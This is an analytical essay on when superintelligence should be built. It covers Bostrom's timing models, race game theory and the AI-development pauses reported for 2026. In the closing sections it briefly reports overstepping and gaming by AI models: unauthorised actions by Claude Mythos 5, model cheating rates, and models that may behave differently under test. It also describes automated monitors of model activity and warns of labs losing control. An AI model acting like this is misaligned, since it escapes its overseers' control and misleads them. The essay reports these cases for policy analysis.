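Bostrom has used the impersonal standard for much of his career. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that people might one day settle a vast region of space, so every year of delay prevents an enormous number of possible lives. Extinction would prevent all of them, and he calculated that reducing its risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. That calculation ignores background hazards, which would almost certainly destroy humanity long before then, so even someone who cares mainly about the distant future has a reason not to wait too long.

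The mathematician Olle Häggström was shocked to see Bostrom now arguing mostly for speed. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom can always disown the conclusion by saying it only follows from one standard, but Bostrom chose to publish this analysis first and might not get to an analysis using the other standard in time. Carlsmith calls leaving out future people a glaring moral omission.

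Bostrom replied that ethics is complicated, so it helps to study one part of it at a time. He also argued that voters and governments care far more about people alive today than about those who might live thousands of years from now. Another reader objected that countries plan for nuclear waste and climate change many decades ahead. Some evidence also supports Bostrom. In a survey by Schubert and colleagues, people asked about extinction in the plainest way did not find it uniquely bad.

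Another argument for leaving future people out is only an argument against giving them full weight. If each counted as much as a living person, there could be so many that the living would hardly matter. But even a small weight changes the results. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. In every case Bostrom tabulated, the launch was at least four years later.

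The wait changes so much because life expectancy hardly varies with the launch date near its peak. Launching somewhat too late lowers the life expectancy of the living only slightly, while the risk of extinction keeps falling. A planner who cares mostly, but not only, about people alive today should therefore wait years longer than Bostrom's table suggests.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

So far the risk has fallen at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks that safety research will probably speed up once AGI exists, because researchers will be able to study the real system and use it to help them. They will solve the easiest problems first, so progress will then slow down again. He models this in phases:

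| Phase | How long it lasts | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| Just after AGI is possible | 3.6 months | 70% |
| Next | 1 year | 25% |
| Later | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| After that | No limit | 2% |

Suppose AGI is five years away, a launch today would carry a 50% risk, and the risk falls by 10% a year both before AGI and in the "later" phase. The risk is then about 30% when AGI arrives, and the best pause is 1.3 years. That pause ends exactly when the fast progress does, with the risk at about 15%. Waiting another year would lower the risk by only 1.5 percentage points, while 2.5% of people would die in the model. The best pause is 3.6 months if today's risk is 20%, and three years if it is 80%.

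Bostrom finds that reaching AGI sooner can be better, because time is most useful just after AGI becomes possible. In the same example with a 50% risk, people who could reach AGI immediately should do so and then pause for about four years. They would launch 11 months before AGI would otherwise have arrived. He summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that we should move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to slow down before deploying it widely. He stresses that the models don't by themselves support any particular policy, and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

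This resembles Carlsmith's idea of saving limited restraint for the sweet spot, but Carlsmith wants developers to slow down while AIs are still too weak to take over. Bostrom's pause could begin later, with a complete system already in the laboratory that developers may no longer be able to contain. The burst of safety progress is worth having only if people can study the system safely, for example by raising its abilities slowly and stopping before it becomes too dangerous.

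The pause also has to last long enough. Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is a few months ahead. It might be able to pause for 3.6 months without losing its lead, but not for 1.3 years unless its rivals pause too.

Fixing the length of a pause in advance is also crude, since people will learn about the system during the pause. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI is, and its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and launch once the results are good enough. In the example with AGI five years away, the average wait is 4.7 months if the initial risk was 1%, and 5.6 years if it was 99%.

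Testing doubles the average wait in that example, from 1.5 to 3 years, and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another of Bostrom's examples, testing cuts the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly, because good results let people launch sooner. People do better on average with tests in all eight of his examples.

The decision-makers in this model know how reliable the tests are. Developers of a real superintelligence might not, particularly if it could recognise when it was being tested. A run of good results could then lead them to launch sooner in the cases where they most needed to wait. Tests also don't help if the people in charge will launch whatever the results.

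### Could people live longer without superintelligence?

Much of the case for launching early rests on the assumption that people alive today will otherwise die within a few decades. Yudkowsky, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, calls "now or never" a false dichotomy. Medical research can continue during a halt, with help from AI systems built for narrow purposes. People who die too soon to benefit could have their brains preserved in the hope that later medicine would revive them. Yudkowsky thinks some combination of these would give even the sick and dying better odds than a rushed superintelligence.

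In Bostrom's model, better medicine would make a much longer pause worthwhile, even if the improvement were still to come. If death rates fell to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI became possible, the 1.3-year pause in the example above would grow to 6.1 years. Bostrom also calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence at the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years today.

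Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found this omission strange in a paper that models safety progress in such detail. The criticism is fair, since Bostrom himself says a breakthrough could change the best date considerably. He replied that research on ageing has been slow so far, but that AI might speed it up before anyone builds superintelligence. He counts this possibility as another reason to pause late.

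Brain preservation would justify waiting only a little longer. Carlsmith points out that even a 50% chance of revival would only halve the background risk of death, and he thinks the true chance is well below 50%. In the simplified model, halving that risk from 2.5% raises the best wait from about 7 years to just over 9. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, but almost nobody uses them.

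### What would people choose?

Even people who care only about themselves would choose different launch dates, which the average obscures. In the simplified model, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 22% a year, a frail person with a 10% chance of dying in any given year should want a launch in about two years. A healthy young adult with a 0.1% chance should prefer to wait about 19 years, though this ignores the fact that the chance of dying rises with age.

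Bostrom recognises that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, and argues that anyone who prioritises the worst off should favour shorter waits. But the launch date is the same for everyone, and a launch that goes wrong would kill young adults as well as the frail people it was meant to save.

Most people also probably don't want what the models assume. Häggström expects that if you offered an average person a thousand years of life in return for even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030, they would think you were mad. People may feel that about 70 years is a full life. Bostrom suspects that this feeling comes from the frailty and loneliness of old age, which superintelligence might end. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. This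 shows that very old people value their remaining time, but not that younger people would risk everyone's lives to live for centuries more.

A surgeon would ask the patient whether to operate. Häggström says that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. When a reader complained that the surgery comparison left out the patient's wishes, Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still want an analysis of the trade-offs. He also expects the real decision to be made through processes that are far from morally ideal. That may be realistic, but it is a good reason to be careful with the comparison, because most of the people put at risk would not have consented.

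### How fast will the danger fall?

The waiting times depend most on *k*, the rate at which research reduces the risk. The table uses the simplified model with a starting risk of 50%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait for an individual (*m* = 2.5%) | Best wait for civilisation (*m* = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | 170 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 39 years |
| 22% | 7 years | 19 years |
| 63% | 3 years | 6 years |

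If research moves quickly, the two standards lead to dates three years apart. If it is very slow, they lead to opposite recommendations, and no compromise date will meet both standards.

Nobody knows *k*, the rate at which the risk falls. Researchers can't work it out from how often today's models cheat, so the risk could be falling by 1% a year or by 20%. Money and AI labour could change the rate. Doubling *k* from 0.25 to 0.5 would cut the individual's best wait from 7 years to less than 5, and the risk at launch from 9% to 5%. Faster safety research is therefore very valuable to people who disagree about almost everything else in these models.

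Progress might also come suddenly. Suppose a launch stays 50% dangerous until somebody finds a reliable way to align a superintelligence, and is safe after that. If the chance of finding it is 10% a year, a person with a 2.5% yearly risk of death has about an 80% chance of living to see a safe launch by waiting for the discovery, compared with 50% by launching now. There is no best launch date in this case, because the choice after 30 years without success is the same as on the first day, provided that the discovery is still as likely as before. Waiting is better for the person unless the chance of discovery falls below 2.5% a year. For civilisation, with a background hazard of 0.1% a year, it is better unless that chance falls below 0.1% a year.

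## Would rivals hold back?

The waiting times in these models apply only if one decision-maker can stop development everywhere. But several companies and at least two governments make their own decisions, and a developer that stops may only be letting someone else launch instead. What each should do depends partly on what it expects the others to do.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players would both do better if they cooperated, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect. A stag hunt is more hopeful. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter should go after whichever animal they expect the other to hunt, so hunting the stag together and chasing hares separately are both stable outcomes.

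Carlsmith thinks the race to superintelligence may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, as people often describe it, because the player who rushes could die as a result. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country alone rushes, 60% if only the rival does, and 10% if neither does.

To complete the game, we need some further assumptions. Suppose the risk is 55% if both rush, and each is then equally likely to win. Extinction is worth 0 to you, a world your country leads is worth 1, a world the rival leads is worth *v*, and a shared world is worth (1 + *v*)/2. If *v* is 0.4, your expected payoffs are:

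| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| **You rush** | 0.50 | 0.315 |

A country should wait if its rival waits and rush if its rival rushes. If the rival sees its own choice the same way, the two countries are in a stag hunt. Each then believes its own project is the safer one, and at least one of them is wrong.

If *v* is below about 0.11, a country does better to rush even if its rival waits. Both countries would still be better off if both waited, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The result also depends on how much waiting reduces the risk. If *v* is 0.4, a country that fully trusts its rival to wait will still prefer to rush unless waiting together brings the risk below about 29%. Slow alignment research therefore weakens the case for restraint, because it makes the wait longer and gives rivals less reason to join it.

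### How much trust does it take?

A government rarely knows what its rival will do. Waiting is its best choice only if it thinks the rival is likely enough to wait too, and the table shows the minimum probability.

| Value of a world the rival leads (*v*) | Chance needed that the rival waits |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | No chance is high enough |
| 0.2 | 83% |
| 0.4 | 54% |
| 0.8 | 22% |
| 1 | 11% |

With *v* at 0.4, two countries that each put the chance at 50% would both rush. They would face a 55% risk of extinction instead of 10%, although both wanted the safer outcome. Carlsmith warns that predictions here can be self-fulfilling. A government that announces its rival will obviously defect gives the rival a reason to defect.

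Scott Alexander gives an argument for a high *v* in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He argues that an aligned superintelligence would create so much wealth that any ruler who wasn't a sadist could let everyone live well, so whether China or America led would matter far less than survival. Alexander also thinks that many people who talk about winning the race are inconsistent about how powerful AI will be. If it is an ordinary technology, like electricity or the car, there is no decisive race to win, and if it is powerful enough for one country to win decisively, alignment should be the main worry.

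This is a good reason to value survival more than victory, but governments may not accept it. People who expect a rival to persecute them or rule forever could reasonably choose a low *v*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

Carlsmith points out that some players may not believe in the risk at all. A government that puts the risk at zero will rush whatever its rival does, and won't want an agreement for everybody to slow down. A more cautious rival then does better to rush too (0.315 versus 0.16). Trust doesn't help here, because the cautious government would be right to expect the other to rush. The cautious government would have to change the other's mind about the danger, or have some way to stop it from rushing.

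The incentive to rush can also be weaker than the table suggests. The 55% figure assumes that only the winner's system can cause extinction. If both countries launch, and either system could independently kill everyone, the chance of survival is 50% × 40%, or 20%. Rushing against a rushing rival is then worth 0.14, less than the 0.16 from staying out, so with *v* at 0.4 a country does better by waiting, whatever its rival does.

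### Racing to the Precipice

Rushing is usually a matter of degree, since a developer can skip some precautions and keep others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams would give up to win. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. The AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

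A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If μ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Lowering *s* by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *s*·*e*. But if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The two effects balance when

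s = μ/(e·n),

and the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*e*·*n*), or zero if μ is at least *e*·*n*. More teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous.

If every team's capability is public, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage over the second-best team, Δ. The leader needs only enough advantage to make overtaking unattractive, so it sets its level of precaution at *s* = Δ/*e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% risk of disaster. With half the enmity and the same lead, it accepts 40%. With a lead of 1 or more, it takes every precaution.

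The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with full enmity and μ = 2.

| What teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The paper's formulas only partly support the conclusion in its summary that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than the other cases, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's.

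Adding teams can also lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues still think that encouraging teams to merge would usually help, and that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

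### Is it safer to know how rivals are doing?

When one side can't see a rival's progress, fear can make it race even if there is no real competition. The Manhattan Project went ahead partly because the American government didn't know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recalls this case and revises the earlier model's result about information.

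Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)),

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that is 0.5 ahead wins 62% of the time if *m* is 1, and more than 99% of the time if *m* is 10.

Public knowledge leads states that are far apart to compete less, but it leads states that are close to cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are very decisive. Superintelligence might be such a case if the first system could quickly prevent all others. If AI improves gradually and rivals can catch up, openness is more likely to help.

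In both models the players choose once, so nobody can respond to a rival that speeds up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety improves at a fixed rate, and a firm at top speed increases its capability faster than that. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds safety, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

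Suppose a year of development at full speed raises a firm's own profits by about 22% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and safety improves half as fast as capability can. If the yearly hazard is the same whenever capability is ahead of safety, the model gives these results:

| Yearly hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing, but not permanent restraint |
| 5–10% | Either racing or restraint |
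| Above 10% | Restraint, but not permanent racing |

In the middle range the firms are in something like a stag hunt. If both slow down, each loses about 5% a year in growth, so both gain if the hazard is higher than that. But a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses about 10% a year, and it won't slow down alone unless the hazard is higher still.

The lowest range is alarming, because a 4% yearly chance of disaster wouldn't stop these firms. They count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

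In the middle range, each firm holds back only if it knows that its rival would notice it speeding up. If a firm can hide its newest models for a year before deploying them, it can race for a year and gain six months on its rival. In the example, with a hazard of 5.5% and firms that discount future profits at 15% a year, the firms stop holding back if a rival's speedup would go unnoticed for more than about a year. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, as METR has done, could shorten this delay.

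The models differ on the effects of information largely because they let players use it in different ways. If teams choose only once, learning that a rival is close just gives them a reason to hurry. If they can watch and respond to each other, the same knowledge lets them slow down without much fear of being cheated. Openness about capabilities therefore helps most when rivals already have some arrangement, even an informal one, for slowing down together.

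### Burning a lead

A developer that is ahead can use up its lead on safety work without its rivals' agreement. A company with a six-month lead could pause development for six months or continue at half speed for a year. Either way, it gains only six extra months before its nearest rival catches up.

Leads between companies are short, only a few months by Bostrom's estimate. Countries may be further apart. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (December 2025), Alexander estimated that America had ten times as much computing power as China, and that this gave it a lead of about one to two years. But no single American company can use up that lead by slowing down, because other American companies would overtake it first. They would all have to slow down together, probably under a law. New methods also spread or are stolen quickly, which shortens a lead while the developer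 is using it.

Racing to get a lead may use up the time for safety work that the lead was meant to provide. Suppose two companies are each four years from building a superintelligence, and one works 25% faster to get ahead. It could build one after 3.2 years, which gives it about ten months to spend on safety before its rival catches up. If the rival speeds up by the same amount, neither has a lead, and both have about ten months less to prepare. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing leaves less time to study AI at each level of capability, and that competition draws people and AI labour away from safety.

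The strategy is more likely to work if the rival also slows down once it has caught up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader slows to the pace of safety research, the follower catches up, and both continue at that pace. If the follower would keep racing, a leader that slowed until they were level and then raced again would lose about 1.5% of its expected profit. That is a small loss for some extra safety, but a firm interested only in profit wouldn't accept it.

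A longer lead can increase the danger between bitter enemies, because the state that is behind may gamble on a technology it hasn't made safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a less hostile or less capable state would use the risky technology only if it caught up.

### Dropping out

A developer with no lead can also slow down or stop, and accept falling behind. Carlsmith calls this dropping out of the race and gives several reasons for it. A developer may refuse to be the one that destroys humanity, even if somebody else would do it anyway. It may hope to reduce the pressure on others a little, or want to follow the policy it thinks everyone in its position should follow. It can also put more of its resources into safety research and share the results.

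Dropping out can make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on who leaves. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, all teams are equally willing to take risks. When enmity is full, μ = 2 and nobody knows anyone's capability, going from five teams to four reduces the risk of disaster from 60% to 50%. In the two-country game, your country is the safer one, so its departure raises the risk from 55% to 60%.

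The usual argument for staying is that the most cautious companies are probably the most likely to leave, but their caution only helps if they can act on it. If competition forces a careful company to take the same shortcuts as its rivals, the world loses little when it leaves and gains from having one fewer competitor.

### Should the careful developer try to win?

If somebody is going to build superintelligence, it seems better for the most careful developer to do it first. Alexander considers this second best to everyone cooperating on a solution, and notes that it matters little until somebody knows how to align an AI.

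Around 2013, MIRI's plan was to build a Friendly AI powerful enough to change the world before anyone built an unfriendly one. Luke Muehlhauser wrote at the time that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or something equivalent to it, building this AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) mocks what followed with an imagined conversation in which people spend fifteen years trying to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness, give up, and then dismiss slowing down AI as too ambitious because it would mean coordinating a lot of people.

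Grace makes a serious case that researchers applied a double standard, meeting enormous technical obstacles with enthusiasm but treating political obstacles as proof that a plan was hopeless. Countries have sometimes held back without any treaty. Hardly any pursue human cloning or genetic enhancement, for example, though Grace thinks these would make them more competitive. If people understood that a technology would probably kill its makers, self-interest would be enough reason not to build it. Restraint is harder with AI because its makers disagree about the danger and earn a great deal while developing it.

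Wei Dai, who argued against MIRI's plan from 2004, returned to the dispute in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). Most people now explain the plan's failure by saying that alignment turned out to be harder than expected. Dai thinks it was a bad plan even if alignment had been easy, for reasons that include the following:

- **Hidden mistakes.** A small team working fast and in secret can't check itself well enough. Cryptographers have published security proofs for anyone to examine and still found years later that an assumption was wrong.
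- **Legitimacy.** The rest of the world had no reason to trust the team with so much power, and a process for gaining its consent would have conflicted with speed and secrecy.
- **Bias.** People tend to think of themselves as good and careful and of others as reckless, so several teams can each conclude that they are the one that ought to win.

One defender replied that somebody will build superintelligence eventually, and that a large international project would have most of the same problems. A second defender thought that nobody should build it, but that if someone was about to, it might be right to go first with a system that really was aligned. Dai doesn't endorse even this exception, because a biased team would decide when it applies.

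A different defence appears in the replies to *Some of Eliezer's founder effects on the AI alignment/x-safety field*, another of Dai's criticisms. It holds that researchers should race to solve alignment, without trying to beat anyone or building superintelligence along the way. Restraint only gives researchers more time, so they still have to find a technical solution. This argument is persuasive, but it supports alignment research more than it supports trying to beat rivals. Another participant compared the original plan to OpenAI's drift from making sure that AI benefits everyone to being the company that builds it.

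The strategy still has supporters in laboratories and governments. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies would use rewards and pressure to bring other countries into a system for governing AI. A coalition that led by several years could take the time to be careful, and could offer others a share of the benefits for staying out of the race. That would be better than dozens of reckless developers competing. But the coalition's members would first have to stay ahead without giving up the safety work that made it desirable for them to win.

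The alignment tax makes it harder for rivals to hold back. Yudkowsky estimates that a careful project needs at least one more year than a careless one that takes two years, so it needs a lead of at least a year just to finish at the same time. A company only a few months ahead would have to cut corners to win, even if it intended to be careful.

Yudkowsky no longer wants anyone to race. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it makes no difference who wins, because nobody can yet give a superintelligence the goals they intend. They consider AI developers worse prepared than the operators of Chernobyl, who had a well-understood reactor and a safety manual and still had a disaster.

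The two-country game supports them if they are right about the odds. Suppose the risk is 99% whichever country builds superintelligence, and *v* is still 0.4. If the rival rushes, joining the race raises your expected payoff from 0.004 to 0.007. If the rival would have waited, rushing loses nearly everything that waiting could have gained. Someone who thinks a careful developer has a 50% chance of success will value winning much more, so part of this dispute is about how hard alignment is.

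Dai's criticism applies even if the odds are better, because it concerns whether a developer could know that it had succeeded. Dai would be less worried if thousands of leading researchers spent years looking for flaws, as cryptographers do before adopting a new standard. A developer trying to stay a few months ahead can't wait years for that review, and may not want to show the researchers how its system works.

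## Which institutions can hold developers back today?

So far, companies have made nearly all the decisions to hold back an AI model. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training and kept some models from the public. Governments have some power over the sale and export of models, but very little over what a company trains or uses inside its laboratory. Power over sales may come too late for a superintelligence, because its developers could lose control of it before selling it.

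### The parts of a decision to refrain

An arrangement that can reliably stop a developer has five working parts:

1. **A threshold**, the level of capability at which development stops unless somebody approves the next step.
2. **A test** that shows whether a model has reached the threshold.
3. **A safety standard** that the developer must meet before it goes on.
4. **An authority** that can say no.
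5. **A penalty** large enough that ignoring the authority doesn't pay.

A company without a set threshold for pausing has to argue about each new model separately, usually when it has the most to gain from going ahead. If it does pause but has no safety standard to meet before resuming, the pause may end simply because people lose patience.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a small-scale arrangement of this kind that the company uses for its own experiments. While a model works, detectors inspect its internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff receive an urgent alert. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, so the burden is on them to justify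 continuing. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly a fifth as much as the activity it watches.

But this system only catches misbehaviour in a model that already exists. The company's own managers make the bigger decision of whether to train a more capable one.

### Companies that stopped themselves

OpenAI said it slowed down in August 2026 because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for dangerous capabilities. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (the training stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it tried smaller ones.

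OpenAI also paused training and evaluation in September. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, write in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". On 28 September OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that researchers had raised safety concerns, and that OpenAI wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker. The delay may have helped, but we would need GPT-6.1's rate on the same test to know.

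OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI therefore has a threshold, tests, a standard and people who can refuse approval, but all of these are within OpenAI or its foundation. OpenAI can also rewrite the framework and plans to do so.

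The tests also have limits. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can try a model in every possible situation. It also reports that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. These models often think about what a test is checking for, so one might have expected them to behave best when they suspected a test. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, but the scores didn't show how often a model would misbehave.

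Anthropic took longer to announce a pause. In mid-August, it said that it didn't need one as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links this pause to two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job.

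Later in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), argued that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies across the whole industry had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

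On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said that no incident or specific concern had prompted it, which distinguishes it from the summer's pause. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

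A six-week delay is a real sacrifice if American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei estimates in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Anthropic hasn't promised to wait for as long as alignment might take. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a full halt infeasible and undesirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't specify what evidence would convince it.

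### A wait between generations

Anthropic is also trying a rule aimed at the capability loop, in which each model helps build the next. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Research on safety and security is exempt. Amodei wants the law to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days.

A fixed wait has more effect when development is faster. The table uses invented development times and assumes that all capability research stops during the wait.

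| Time needed to build the next model | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 134 days | 210 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 120 days |
| 3 days | 17 days | 93 days |

At the slowest of these speeds, the 14-day rule adds only 12% to the time each generation takes. If AI could build its own successor in three days, the same rule would make each generation take nearly six times as long. A company could go through at most about 26 generations a year. The rule would therefore slow an intelligence explosion much more than it slows today's development.

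In practice, this restraint is weaker than it appears in the table, because researchers can keep using the previous model. They also have to decide which work counts as safety research. Making a model better at finding software flaws, for example, could help both defenders and the company's next training run.

### Can outsiders tell that a company has paused?

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to continue. The delay also wasn't new, since the company had told investors in October that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. Meanwhile, it had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

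The warning to investors is also a reason to believe the delay is real, because false statements in a prospectus can have legal consequences. Tech Trenches accepts this. The sceptic's stronger argument is that a delay that only the company can verify gives its rivals little reason to slow down.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi makes a different criticism. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's good safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that leading the field makes this easier but also speeds up AI development. thezvi replies that even the best practices are still woefully inadequate, so getting companies to copy them isn't worth the faster development.

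The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was a first attempt to add an outside check. Trump and executives from six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems.

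An independent board committee could reject a training run. But the Accord sets no capability threshold, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The Accord also carries no legal penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

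### A speed limit based on perplexity

Companies that want to stop at the same point need to measure capability in the same way. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. He published OpenAI's own figures in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, although they would show competitors how much progress it had made.

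A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Suppose that a passage has three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is

(1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(−1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4.

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

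On OpenAI's main test, which uses the company's own code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on a first limit and not pass it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors.

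Perplexity can track progress for longer than an ordinary benchmark can. Models soon get nearly full marks on a benchmark, while perplexity has kept falling through many generations. It also works whether humans or AIs did the research. In thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*|, a METR employee speaking personally considered it much better than a limit on computing power, because much of AI's contribution to research seems to consist of getting more from the same computing power.

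On 30 November, Altman and Brockman took up the idea, proposing that companies limit how far AI may exceed human ability and show that they have adequate safeguards before raising the limit. This would give the industry the beginnings of a safety standard, but it still wouldn't give anyone the authority to stop a company that disagreed.

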